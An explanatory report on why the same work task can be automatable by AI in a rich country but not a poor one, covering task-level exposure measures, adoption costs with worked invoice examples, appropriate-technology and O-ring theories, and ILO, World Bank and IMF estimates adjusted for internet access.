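# Why the same task can be automated in one economy and not in another: infrastructure, software, skills and institutions as limits on AI in low-income countries

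## What does it mean for a task to be automatable in one country and not in another?

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people would otherwise do. Economists who estimate how much work artificial intelligence (AI) could change usually break jobs into tasks, rate each task by what current technology can do with it, and apply the same ratings in every country. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, instead used a language model, a program that reads and writes text, to rate about 18,800 work tasks separately for each of 124 countries and give a short reason for each rating. The May 2026 version compares some of the reasons given for the same task in a rich country and a poor one.

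One of the tasks is buying and selling stocks, bonds and other securities on behalf of investment dealers. According to the model, this work is highly automatable in Australia because trading algorithms and predictive systems have largely displaced the people who entered orders by hand. The model wrote that Burundi's financial infrastructure lacks the electronic trading systems needed for automation.

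The model rated calculating costs for bills or commissions as automatable in both Saudi Arabia and Burundi. Its explanation for Saudi Arabia cited enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which joins a firm's accounts, stock, payroll and orders in one system, while its explanation for Burundi cited standard business software. In the comparison of Greece and Somalia, it rated therapeutic wound care as not automatable in either country. Its explanations for the two countries used nearly the same words, citing the need for skilled hands, clinical judgement and direct contact with the patient.

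Local constraints change the answer only for securities trading. No machine can reliably dress a wound even in Greece, so better clinics or steadier power would not make the task automatable in Somalia. Software for adding up a bill needs so little local support that the model rated Burundi as having enough. The technology for securities trading already works, but it depends on something that Australia has and that the model rated Burundi as lacking. Economists call this a complement, meaning anything a technology needs in order to be useful, such as power, digital records, skilled staff or a legal rule.

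A model generated these explanations, which Garg and colleagues label "classifier justifications", and nobody checked them by visiting a brokerage in Burundi or a clinic in Somalia. The examples are therefore useful for drawing a distinction, but they cannot establish what Burundi's offices contain. The three tasks are also not a representative sample, because Garg and colleagues picked the pairs to show how far the wording can diverge or coincide. Near-identical explanations, like those for wound care, made up only 0.4% of the pairs they compared.

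### The terms

A task is one unit of work within a job, such as calculating a bill. Exposure is an estimate of how far existing technology could take over or change a task. It is not a forecast of job losses, though newspapers often report it as one.

Researchers use different thresholds for counting a task as exposed. The most cited scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), that paper counts a task as exposed if a tool built on a large language model would cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality. The Atlas uses a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, technology offers no credible way to move work away from people, and at level 1, it may help without materially reducing the labour involved. At level 2, it could take over a meaningful share of the task while people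 stay central, and at level 3, it could take over a large share. Only levels 2 and 3 count as exposed.

The more important difference is that the Atlas definition requires the technology to do the work at sufficient "quality, reliability, and effective cost". A tool's ability to halve the time a task takes depends mostly on the tool and the person using it, but whether the cost is acceptable depends on what that person earns and what the employer has to buy first. Both differ between Burundi and Australia.

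Exposure can lead to substitution, where technology reduces the labour a task needs, or to augmentation, where it raises the output of people who stay central to the task. In the October 2026 revision of the Atlas, Garg and colleagues give staff scheduling as a case where software can replace much of the routine work, once data on staff availability and expected demand are in a form it can process. In food-safety monitoring, technology can flag a risk, but a worker still has to judge it. In the May version, Garg and colleagues report that 53.7% of the exposed ratings carried the label "both", for tasks where the outcome depends mainly on the workers' abilities and on how the employer organises the work. A high exposure score for billing could therefore mean fewer clerks, or the same clerks sending out more bills.

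"Low-income" has a fixed meaning too. The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per person. For its 2026 fiscal year, low-income economies were those with $1,135 or less per person in 2024. The lower-middle group ran up to $4,495 and the upper-middle group up to $13,935, with high-income economies above that. The list in force from July 2026 covers 218 economies, of which 11% are low-income, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* A country's income group is weak evidence about conditions in any particular workplace. Togo left the low-income group that month mainly because a census had cut the estimate of its population by 11.7%, which raised its estimated income per person without changing its offices or power lines.

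### Capability, feasible exposure and adoption

Much confusion about AI in poorer countries comes from mixing up three claims: that a machine can do a task, that it would be worth using in a given place, and that people there use it. In billing, for example, some of these claims can be true while others are false.

Capability is what a technology can do under good conditions, wherever it is used. In both Burundi and Saudi Arabia, a program can multiply quantities by prices, apply a commission and print the total.

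Feasible exposure is narrower and covers only tasks whose automation would work and be worth the cost in the ordinary workplaces of a particular country. For example, a wholesaler in Bujumbura, Burundi's largest city, that wants to automate billing needs a computer, electricity during working hours, someone who can run the program, and a record of what left the warehouse and at what price. If that record is a paper ledger, somebody has to type it in first, which may take as long as doing the arithmetic by hand. The clerk's time saved must also be worth more than the equipment and software cost.

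Adoption is actual use. The wholesaler may have everything on that list and still keep using a pocket calculator because the owner trusts the clerk, has never seen the program, or does not want a digital record of sales.

The model's verdicts on billing in the two countries are similar, but its reasons differ. For Saudi Arabia, its explanation was that ERP software routinely does the job, which is close to a claim about adoption. For Burundi, its explanation was that business software is "already capable" of doing it, which is closer to a claim about capability. Neither explanation shows that automated billing would pay in a typical Burundian firm, although the rating is supposed to mean that it would. Garg and colleagues state clearly that their scores measure feasible exposure, not adoption or changes in employment and wages.

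In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two language models rate how much of each task an AI agent, a program that can carry out a series of steps on a computer, could do with the technology of October 2026. Weighting the results by employment in 146 countries, they estimate that agents could do at least part of the work in tasks that take up 35.2% of the world's working time, and all of the work in tasks that take up 2.5%. They call this index of capability an upper bound. People may still do a task with the top rating where they are cheaper than the agent, where the agent cannot access the computer systems involved, or where nobody will take responsibility for its mistakes.

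Even a capability score can implicitly depend on local conditions. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño told their raters to judge technical feasibility and ignore legal limits. Yet their scheme also records an "accountability" barrier, which keeps a task from being rated as fully delegable where a law or licence requires a human to perform it or sign for it. Their example is the radiology report, which a licensed radiologist must sign. These rules differ between countries, and a single global rating cannot capture the differences.

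The three levels are roughly nested for a country as a whole, with adoption inside feasible exposure and feasible exposure inside capability. A single firm can be an exception because the Atlas's ratings describe typical settings. A foreign-owned bank with its own generator and a link to head office may automate work that would make no sense for the business next door to automate, but that would not show that the country's rating was wrong.

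### Different tasks, or different conditions

A job can be less exposed in a poor country than in a rich one because people with the same job title do different tasks, or because they do the same task under different conditions. Garg and colleagues make this distinction in the October revision, and it affects whether better equipment would change the job. A computer and a reliable socket could change the work of a shop's bookkeeper who calculates costs by hand, but they would leave most of the job unchanged if the bookkeeper spends most of the day fetching stock and chasing debts in person.

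The best evidence on how tasks differ between countries comes from surveys of workers. *Workers’ Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) uses surveys from 53 countries that ask, among other things, how often a person calculates prices, costs or budgets, fills in forms, or uses a spreadsheet. It converts the answers into an AI exposure score for each worker and examines why national averages differ. Differences in what people do within the same occupation accounted for 78% of the variance between countries, far more than differences in which occupations people hold. The figure excludes farmers, and the surveys in many of the poorer countries covered only towns and cities, so it leaves out a large part of the workforce in those countries.

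*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a working paper of the International Labour Organization (ILO), compares shop sales assistants in Poland and Guinea-Bissau, two countries where the job is common. Nearly all the assistants in Poland have internet access, compared with 4.3% in Guinea-Bissau. A chatbot that helps with customers' questions or stock lists may suit the work equally well in both countries but be out of reach in Guinea-Bissau.

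The two explanations overlap, because conditions shape tasks over time. A manager without a computer does not fill in spreadsheets, and this appears in a survey as a difference in tasks. Lewandowski and colleagues found that the share of workers using computers in a country's various sectors accounted for between 24% and 45% of the variation in exposure between countries, depending on which other measure of development they included. They present this only as an association, but it suggests that some differences in tasks between countries result from years without equipment.

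### How fixed scores hide both

Most published estimates cannot detect either difference because researchers usually build them from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes American occupations task by task. Release 30.2 holds 18,796 task statements for 923 occupations, along with workers' survey answers about how important and how frequent each task is. Researchers everywhere rely on it because, as the review *AI and jobs* (2025) notes, few other countries have anything as detailed.

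The researchers, or a language model working for them, rate each task once. They then combine the ratings into a score for each occupation, giving more weight to tasks that take up more of the job:

occupation score = (share of task 1 × rating of task 1) + (share of task 2 × rating of task 2) + …

To cover other countries, they match the American job titles to an international list of occupations and multiply each score by the number of people who hold that job in each country. Each occupation therefore has a fixed score, the same in every country, and only the employment numbers vary.

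Suppose an American billing clerk spends 60% of the day on calculations, which are rated 1, and 40% with customers, which is rated 0. The occupation then scores 0.6. A fixed score would also assign 0.6 to two clerks in a poorer country who should score lower. One spends only 20% of the day on calculations and should score 0.2, because the shares of time differ. The other spends 60% of the day on calculations but works in an office without electricity, and should score 0, because calculations there should be rated 0.

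Sometimes the method itself includes the missing complement. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a recent index of this type, has a separate class for tasks that AI can speed up only with additional software or changes in how an organisation works. The index still counts this class as a form of exposure, and its rating doesn't measure whether firms in a given country could make the changes.

*The Delegation Divide* estimates that agents could at least partly take over 22.5% of employment in low-income countries and 48.7% in high-income ones. By construction, the whole gap comes from poorer countries having more people in farming, crafts and other physical jobs. It therefore cannot show whether the same work is harder to automate in those countries, and Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño say explicitly that it is not evidence of this.

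The American list also has few task statements for some of those jobs. Only 193 belong mainly to skilled farming, forestry and fishery work, which employs a large share of people in low-income countries. When Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño replaced O\*NET with a European list of occupational skills, their measure rose about a third less steeply with national income. The European list also describes work in rich economies, so it isn't necessarily the right one, but the change shows how much a global estimate can depend on whose jobs the list describes. Lund and colleagues note that O\*NET also has no separate category for data workers, who prepare the material on which AI systems depend, often in poorer countries.

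Replacing the American list with another country's would not solve the problem. The ILO's index draws on nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's classification of occupations. Gmyrek and colleagues, who use the index, acknowledge that it still assumes the same mix of tasks in every country. They conclude that such scores overstate how much generative AI, which produces text and images, affects developing countries.

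Each of the newer measures relaxes one assumption and keeps the other. Lewandowski and colleagues let the mix of tasks vary between countries, but they convert survey answers into exposure with a formula estimated on American workers, so an hour of spreadsheet work counts the same everywhere. The Atlas lets a task's rating vary between countries but keeps the American task list. For the tasks on that list, local conditions appear to make a large difference. Garg and colleagues found that 43.2% of all task ratings in low-income economies changed from exposed under American conditions to unexposed under local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income economies. Both figures are based on ratings by the same model that rated trading and billing.

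## Why would an employer leave to people a task that software can do?

An employer who could buy software for a task will usually keep people on it if people cost less. The comparison depends on wages, but also on how often the task comes up, whether the records are on paper, and what mistakes cost. A simple inequality covers most of this. Let F be the yearly fixed cost of the software, including equipment, set-up and training. Let N be the number of units of work in a year, c the cost of running the software on one unit, and d the cost of putting one unit's records in digital form. Automation pays if

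F/N + c + d < labour cost per unit

A large business can spread F over many units. The costs c and d come back with every unit, however large the business is.

### An invoice in two economies

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a clerk needs five minutes to prepare an invoice. In the first economy the clerk costs the employer $24 an hour, or $2.00 per invoice. In the second the clerk costs $1.20 an hour, or $0.10 per invoice. The same software costs $3,000 a year plus $0.05 per invoice in both economies, and the sales records are already digital, so d is zero.

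Before the fixed cost, the software saves $1.95 per invoice in the first economy and $0.05 in the second. Dividing the $3,000 fixed cost by those savings gives a break-even volume of about 1,540 invoices a year in the first economy and 60,000 in the second. Wages differ by a factor of 20 but break-even volumes differ by a factor of 39, because the running cost equals half of the labour saving in the second economy and very little of it in the first. One clerk can prepare 1,540 invoices in about three weeks. Preparing 60,000 would keep two and a half clerks busy all year, which is far more billing than a small trader has.

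Paper records can rule out automation where labour is cheap. Suppose the sales are in a paper ledger, and someone has to spend three minutes typing in each one. In the second economy the typing costs $0.06, which raises the cost per invoice to $0.11, not counting the $3,000. A clerk does the whole job for $0.10, so automation never pays, at any volume. In the first economy the typing costs $1.20, yet the software still pays above 4,000 invoices a year. It saves two minutes of labour per invoice, worth $0.80 in the first economy but only $0.04 in the second, which is less than the running cost.

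The cost of mistakes can reverse the result. Suppose a wrong invoice costs the business $20 in lost payments and disputes, and that clerks get 2% of invoices wrong while the software gets 0.5% wrong. The software then avoids $0.30 of losses per invoice, and it pays in the second economy above roughly 10,300 invoices a year, even with paper records. The saving is large enough there because the cost of a mistake depends on the value of the goods, and a container of imported cement is expensive in both economies. Lower software quality has the opposite effect. If the software makes extra mistakes with local product names that cost $0.04 per invoice, an employer in the first economy would hardly notice, but the break-even volume in the second rises to 300,000 invoices a year, even with digital records.

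Cheaper AI has a limited effect if only the running cost falls. Even with c at zero, the second economy needs 75,000 invoices a year to break even if its records are still on paper. The break-even volume falls much further, to about 4,290 invoices a year, or 17 per working day, if a program can read photographs of the ledger for $0.02 a sale, costs $0.01 a sale to run and comes as a $300 subscription.

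| Invented case | Break-even invoices a year, clerk at $24 an hour | Break-even invoices a year, clerk at $1.20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Digital records | 1,540 | 60,000 |
| Digital records, software's extra mistakes cost $0.04 an invoice | 1,570 | 300,000 |
| Paper records, typed in by hand | 4,000 | never |
| Paper records, software avoids $0.30 of mistakes an invoice | 2,860 | 10,300 |
| Paper records, software free to run | 3,750 | 75,000 |
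| Photographed records, low running cost, $300 subscription | 150 | 4,290 |

The example uses the same F everywhere, but part of F may be local staff time, which is cheaper in the second economy. If half of the $3,000 were local labour at the local wage, F would fall to $1,575 and the break-even volume with digital records would fall to 31,500, still about 20 times the figure for the first economy.

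### Machines go where wages are high

Economists formalised this reasoning well before current AI systems. In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, Zeira (1998) modelled inventions that reduce the labour a producer needs but increase the capital. Producers adopt these inventions only where wages are high enough to justify the extra capital, which in the model means countries that are already productive. Adoption therefore widens the productivity gap between countries. Producers in high-wage countries buy the machines and become more productive still. Those in low-wage countries keep using workers, so output per worker stays low, which helps keep wages low.

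Wages also respond to automation. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) treat production as a set of tasks and ask how work shifts between labour and capital as researchers automate old tasks and invent new ones for people. In their model, if renting capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, machines do every task. Otherwise, automation and the creation of new tasks both continue. Automation lowers the cost of producing with labour, which weakens the incentive to automate further. In the invoice example, clerks who lose their jobs and look for other work would hold down pay in nearby offices, so the next employer would need to handle more invoices before the software was worth buying.

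### What the costs look like in practice

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, made an early attempt to test this kind of condition with real costs. They asked which visual tasks would be cheaper for American businesses to automate with computer vision (software that interprets images) than to leave to workers. They hand-picked 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting products for damage, from the O\*NET task list. They surveyed people who knew each task about the accuracy it requires, estimated the data and computing needed to build a system that accurate, and compared its cost over five years with the pay of the workers involved. The engineering costs came from one case study, which put them at $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it.

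The paper's example is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their work checking ingredients. Automating the checks could save roughly $14,000 a year, far less than a vision system costs. Most American firms were in the same position. At the costs of the time, the visual tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the pay that goes to such tasks. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

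The result depends heavily on fixed costs and how many users share them. The share worth automating rose to 49% when Svanberg and colleagues assumed free data, free computing and a small engineering team, and to 88% when they assumed that one system served the whole American economy. It rose only to 30% when they assumed that the system was twice as valuable as the worker it replaced. This suggests that, for a poor country, sharing a system among many users matters more than making it more capable.

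Low wages increase the number of bakeries that would have to share the system for it to break even. In a rough calculation with the same figures, the stripped-down system costs about $723,000 over five years at the paper's 5% discount rate. Counting only wages, about 11 bakeries would have to share it at the American wage, and about 220 at a twentieth of that wage. The figure of 220 is too high for a system built at home, because local engineers would also be cheaper, but not for one bought from abroad at the foreign price.

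Svanberg and colleagues simulated several rates at which the cost of a system might fall. If it halved every year, half of the visual work, measured by pay, would be worth automating by 2026. If it fell by 10% a year, the share would not reach half even by 2042. They doubted that general-purpose models would soon make custom systems unnecessary, partly because progress in those models seemed to be slowing, but the slowdown they expected has not happened. Their other reason, that some tasks need specialised data, holds up better. One manufacturer in their case studies wanted software to identify its own parts from customers' photographs, and no outside developer is likely to have pictures of every part in its catalogue.

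*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, considers the option of automating only part of a task. Good accuracy is often cheap, but the last step to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more, so the cheapest arrangement is often software for the easy cases and a person for the rest. Li and colleagues estimate that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for visual tasks, mostly in this partial way. The two papers measure different things, so the drop from 23% to 11% doesn't mean that automation became less attractive between 2024 and 2026. As in the earlier paper, the share rises sharply when many firms use one system.

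Partial automation matters for low-wage economies because employing people to handle the remaining cases costs little there. A firm stops paying for greater accuracy once the next improvement costs more than the labour it saves, and it reaches that point sooner when wages are low. A low-wage firm could therefore buy the same software as a high-wage firm but leave many more of the difficult cases to its staff.

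Both papers use American wages and firms. Research on poorer countries has started from the labour that AI saves. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, used data on AI usage to estimate what the time AI now saves would have cost in labour. The total is $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. In developing economies, nearly all of the value comes from a small group of professionals. The adoption condition predicts this, since an hour of a lawyer's time is worth more than an hour of a clerk's. But the finding is weak evidence for the condition, because professionals are also more likely to have a computer and to read English. Fan and Nguyen find that AI use is held back where English is not an official language.

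Low wages protect some workers much less than others. A call centre in a poor country that serves foreign customers receives its work in digital form, so d is close to zero, and a developer can spread F over similar work worldwide. The running cost is then the only barrier to automating the work. The AI Frontiers essay *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* argues that AI systems able to stand in for remote workers would probably cost much less than people in developing countries. That is a forecast about more capable systems, but a clerk who keeps a paper ledger for a local employer is clearly safer than one who answers email for a foreign company.

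### Tools built for other people's workplaces

F, c and d also depend on what developers decide to build. Most developers build for customers in rich countries, and economists have long argued about how much this disadvantages everyone else.

Basu and Weil (1996), in *Appropriate Technology and Growth*, assume that each technology fits a particular combination of inputs, so a better combine harvester does little for a farmer with a hoe. Most growth models assume instead that a better technique for making a product improves all the other ways of making it. In Basu and Weil's model, improvements spread slowly even if knowledge moves freely and adoption costs nothing, because poor countries don't yet have the mix of capital and labour that makes the new technology useful.

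Acemoglu and Zilibotti (2001), in *Productivity Differences*, make a similar argument about skills. In the data they used, rich countries accounted for over 90% of the world's research and development spending. Inventors there had little reason to design for poorer countries, where weak patent protection made it hard to earn anything from an invention. They designed machines for the skilled workers around them, and poorer countries then had to run those machines with less skilled staff.

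In the early 1960s the American company Cummins arranged for Komatsu in Japan and Kirloskar in India to produce the same truck engine. The Japanese plant soon matched American quality and cost, but costs at the Indian plant were 3.5 to 4.1 times the American level. Acemoglu and Zilibotti attribute the difference to India's shortage of workers who could convert techniques and produce new technical drawings and specifications.

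To look beyond a single case, Acemoglu and Zilibotti also compared productivity in 27 manufacturing industries across 22 countries. The poorer countries lagged further behind in industries that need less skill. Their average productivity was 30% of the American level in the nine most skill-intensive industries and 22% in the nine least skill-intensive. If poor countries simply lacked advanced technology, the gap should have been widest in the industries that need the most skill. Acemoglu and Zilibotti had predicted the pattern they found, because skilled work is scarce in poor countries and its products therefore sell for relatively high prices. Their model also came closer than a standard one to the actual gap in output per worker. The standard model predicted that poorer countries would produce 41% as much per worker as the United States, theirs predicted 28%, and the true figure was 21%.

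These numbers describe factories in the last century, and AI may need less skill from its users than a diesel engine plant did, as a later section discusses. More recent evidence comes from farming. Breeders develop modern seeds against particular pests and diseases, so the seeds can be poorly suited to conditions elsewhere. According to research discussed in the review *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026), this mismatch could explain up to 20% of the differences in farm productivity between countries.

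The two lines of theory disagree about whether the problem goes away. Basu and Weil expect countries with the same policies to reach the same income eventually, even if they start far apart. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a country whose needs are poorly matched to the frontier technology eventually grows as fast as the leaders but stays further behind them for as long as the mismatch lasts.

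For AI, much depends on whether anyone adapts the tools to local needs. Software that reads handwritten ledgers would be most useful where people still keep them, but a customer there will pay at most $0.10 to save five minutes of work. A developer can earn up to twenty times as much by saving an American clerk the same five minutes.

### When one weak link spoils the rest

A suitable and affordable tool may still earn little if something else in the business goes wrong. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his theory after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. He gives each task a quality q, defined as the share of the product's maximum value that survives after a worker has done the task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a small flaw every time. Leaving capital aside, expected output is

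maximum output × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The qualities of the tasks multiply. If quality halves in two of them, say machine maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75%, and so does the return to doing any other task better.

Suppose that billing software raises the quality of invoices from 0.90 to 0.99. In a business whose other tasks together preserve 90% of the product's value, output rises by about 8% of its maximum. In a business where power cuts and late deliveries reduce that share to 45%, the same improvement in invoices raises output by about 4% of its maximum.

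A company can try to replace the weak link itself. When McDonald's could not buy good enough beef in Russia and was not allowed to import it, it arranged its own production. Firms can likewise use generators and private internet connections, but these add to F, and Kremer points out that a longer production chain has more places where something can break. He also argues that markets may fail to fix weak links in public services such as electricity and communications. His theory would help explain why firms in poor countries are small, often a single household, since complicated production is only profitable where few people make mistakes. Small firms have few invoices, so the theory is also relevant to N.

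Kremer's model assumes multiplication, which suits some kinds of work better than others. A failed seal can destroy a shuttle, but a late invoice usually only delays payment. Kremer notes that each of the patterns he explains could have other causes.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to machines. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, so automating one task changes how much the firm gains from automating another. A firm may have to automate several tasks at once or none, and workers' income can rise if their remaining tasks are the ones that limit production. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other, measures that add up task ratings, as most exposure scores do, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

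*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about the order of work, in which AI carries out unbroken chains of neighbouring steps. In the invoice example, the $0.06 typing cost arises only because the previous step, recording the sale, happens on paper. A larger system might record the sale, update the stock and print the invoice for $6,000 a year plus $0.10 per sale. It would save 15 minutes of labour per sale, worth $0.30 in the second economy, so it would pay for itself above 30,000 sales a year. Billing software on its own never pays for itself there, so an estimate that rates billing alone would miss the savings from the larger system.

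### Scarce experts

Some workers can be expensive to hire even where average wages are low. Kremer observes that bottlenecks create high returns to whatever skill is missing. In Acemoglu and Zilibotti's model, the ratio of skilled to unskilled pay is proportional to the square root of the scarcity of skilled workers. If a country has a quarter as many skilled workers per unskilled worker as another country with the same technology, its pay ratio is twice as high.

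This can make automation attractive in an economy where billing software is a waste of money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an accountant in the second economy charges $15 an hour and needs two hours for a tax return. Software that costs $2 a return, with the same $3,000 fixed cost, saves money above about 107 returns a year, compared with 60,000 for the clerk's invoices.

Evidence on pay supports the argument only modestly. The blog post *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, by danbjork, cites research that finds slightly higher wage returns to a college education in lower-income countries. These returns are relative to other workers' pay in the same country, but a software licence costs the same in dollars regardless of local wages. An accountant who earns ten times the local average may still cost less than an American bookkeeper.

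The case for software is stronger where there is no expert to hire at any price. With no labour cost to consider, the employer compares the cost of the software with the value of getting the work done at all. A farming cooperative without an agronomist might gain a great deal from software that identifies crop diseases, and the same applies to a clinic without a specialist. Estimates that start from existing jobs cannot include this gain, because nobody in the country is employed to do the work.

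Even a valuable service needs customers who can pay for it. In Kremer's terms, a correct diagnosis is also worth little if no nearby shop sells the treatment. Someone also has to notice when the software is wrong. danbjork expects automated knowledge work to need oversight from people with deep expertise, and only better-off developing countries such as Brazil and India may have enough of them. The software is valuable to the cooperative because experts are scarce, but that scarcity also means the cooperative has no one to check the diagnosis.

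## How far do exposure estimates fall when internet access and actual job content are counted?

Poorer countries come out well below rich ones even with fixed scores, which reflect only each country's mix of jobs. Researchers have tried to correct these scores by accounting for whether exposed workers are online and what tasks they actually do. Both corrections lower the figures further, but the data behind them are weakest in the poorest countries.

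### What fixed scores give

*The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Demombynes, Langbein and Weber, 2025) applies a fixed index to labour force surveys from 25 countries with 3.5 billion people. The index, which Edward Felten and colleagues published in 2021, compares the capabilities of AI applications such as translation and image recognition with the abilities that each American occupation requires. Demombynes and colleagues rescaled it so that dancers score 0, bus drivers about 50 and financial managers 100. The average worker scored 63 in high-income countries, 49 in upper-middle-income countries, 44 in lower-middle-income countries and 37 in low-income countries.

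These scores are positions on a scale, not percentages of jobs, although Demombynes and colleagues treat a score of 62 as 62% of workers at one point in their conclusion. They found that 12% of workers in low-income countries and 15% in lower-middle-income countries were in the most exposed of four bands. Only four of the 25 countries were low-income. Scores also varied a lot within income groups. Among lower-middle-income countries, for example, Tanzania scored 39 and Mongolia 54.

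The surveys recorded occupations in 572 categories, which helps to distinguish workers whom broader categories would group together. Agricultural workers had an average exposure score of 41 in the United States and 27 in the low-income countries. Nearly half of those in the United States were production managers, while nearly half of those in the low-income countries were subsistence farmers or crop labourers. Because people with the same job title can still do different work, Demombynes and colleagues describe their results for poorer countries as an upper bound.

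*The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) applied the International Labour Organization's (ILO's) occupation scores to 141 countries. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, and the share of white-collar workers alone accounted for 91% of the variation between countries. About 69% of Burundi's exposure came from subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers, who each have a low score but are very numerous. Burundi's average is therefore a poor measure of exposure in its offices. Murugan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they ignore differences in tasks within an occupation.

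The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) counts jobs instead of averaging scores, and estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. The gap is much smaller for jobs that AI could make more productive, which the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) puts at 16.2% and 18.7%. The World Bank adapted its exposure estimates from the ILO working paper by Gmyrek and colleagues, so these figures are not independent support for the ILO's work.

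Agreement between indices is also weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems. The World Bank compared six exposure measures and found correlations between 0.55 and 0.91. But all six give an occupation the same score in every country, so they could agree closely and still share the same error about Ghana.

### One readiness score for a whole country

In 2024, researchers at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. They also published an AI Preparedness Index, which scores each country on digital infrastructure, skills and labour-market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. The index can serve as a rough correction to the exposure estimates, because a job counted as exposed is less likely to change in a country that is badly prepared.

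However, a single national score discounts every task equally. A score for Burundi would discount billing as heavily as securities trading, and a bank in the capital as heavily as a village shop.

### Counting exposed jobs

The ILO working paper goes further by examining the workers who hold the exposed jobs. It follows a 2024 study of Latin America by two of the same researchers, Gmyrek and Winkler, with Santiago Garganta. According to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), that study found that generative AI could affect 26% to 38% of jobs in the region, but that only 2% to 5% faced a serious risk of automation. It also found that workers without adequate digital access held about 17 million of the jobs that could have benefited.

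The newer study begins with a score for each occupation. The ILO had asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks. Experts reviewed the answers, and a model extended them to the full Polish list of nearly 30,000 tasks. Gmyrek and colleagues then sort occupations by the average and spread of their task scores.

The study uses the spread of task scores within a job to separate automation from augmentation. Suppose one job has four tasks that score 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. AI could do a good part of every task, leaving little that clearly needs a person. A second job has tasks that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. AI could take over the first two tasks but do little of the other two, so a person would probably stay and get more done. On this basis, the study sorts exposed occupations into four gradients. It treats the top two, which include many clerical jobs, as open to automation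 and the lower two as open to augmentation. This is a judgement about the structure of a job, and an employer could still use the time saved in the second job to employ fewer people.

The next step is to count the people in each occupation. Gmyrek and colleagues had detailed surveys for 50 countries. For most others, they used average scores from a "donor" country with a similar mix of occupations, internet use, income, region and population. Together, these covered 135 countries and about two-thirds of the world's employment. About 32% of employment was exposed in high-income economies and about 15% in low-income ones.

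Most of the difference in exposure between high-income and low-income countries comes from jobs open to automation. In high-income countries, 17% of women and 11% of men hold such jobs, compared with less than 3% of either in low-income countries. Jobs open to augmentation are spread more evenly because they include occupations found in countries at every income level, such as shop assistants and drivers.

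The 15% estimate is uncertain even before any correction. An earlier ILO estimate used the same occupation scores but gave 11% for low-income countries and 34% for high-income ones, so the difference between the two estimates comes from which countries the researchers included and how they filled gaps in employment data.

### Taking out workers who are offline

Gmyrek and colleagues then multiply the share of jobs that are exposed by the share of those workers who have internet access. In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed and 10% of the people in them are online:

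0.12 × 0.10 = 0.012, or 1.2% of all workers

In Switzerland, about a third of workers have exposed jobs, and all of them are online. Switzerland's exposure is nearly three times Mali's before the correction and nearly 30 times Mali's after it.

Most of the 1.2% seem to live in well-off households. The study reports that 26% of workers in the richest fifth of Malian households have jobs that AI could augment, but that "only 22 percent" have the necessary internet access. This is consistent with the national total only if the 22% is a share of the workers in those jobs, not of all workers in the richest fifth. Those with access would then make up about 1.1% of the whole workforce, so almost none of the 1.2% would live in the other four-fifths of households.

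In the countries with internet data, 441.8 million jobs are open to augmentation, but the workers in 66.9 million of them (15.1%) have no internet access. This share is much smaller than Mali's because the total includes rich countries where nearly everyone is online. The countries covered have 43% of the world's employment. China and many low-income countries are missing, so Gmyrek and colleagues think the true gap is considerably larger.

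The 2024 study of Latin America found a far bigger shortfall, with nearly half of the jobs that could have gained from AI lacking the basic digital technology to do so. The two studies differ in their samples and in how they measure access. The 2024 study looked at access to digital technology at work, while the newer one mostly measures whether a person is online at home or in daily life. A shop assistant with an internet connection at home but no computer at work would count as having access only in the newer study.

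### Why the losses might come before the gains

In low-income countries, the few people whose jobs are open to automation are mostly online. Among university graduates there, 13.2% hold such jobs, and 72% of that group have internet access. Workers who could use AI as a helper are often not online. In Guinea-Bissau, for example, only 7.8% of car, taxi and van drivers have internet access. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that the disruption from generative AI may reach developing countries faster than the productivity gains.

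The study also raises concerns about jobs that do not exist yet. In today's rich countries, office work gave many women and young people a first step into stable employment. If software does that work from the start, poorer countries may never create those jobs in large numbers, an outcome the study calls a "white-collar bypass".

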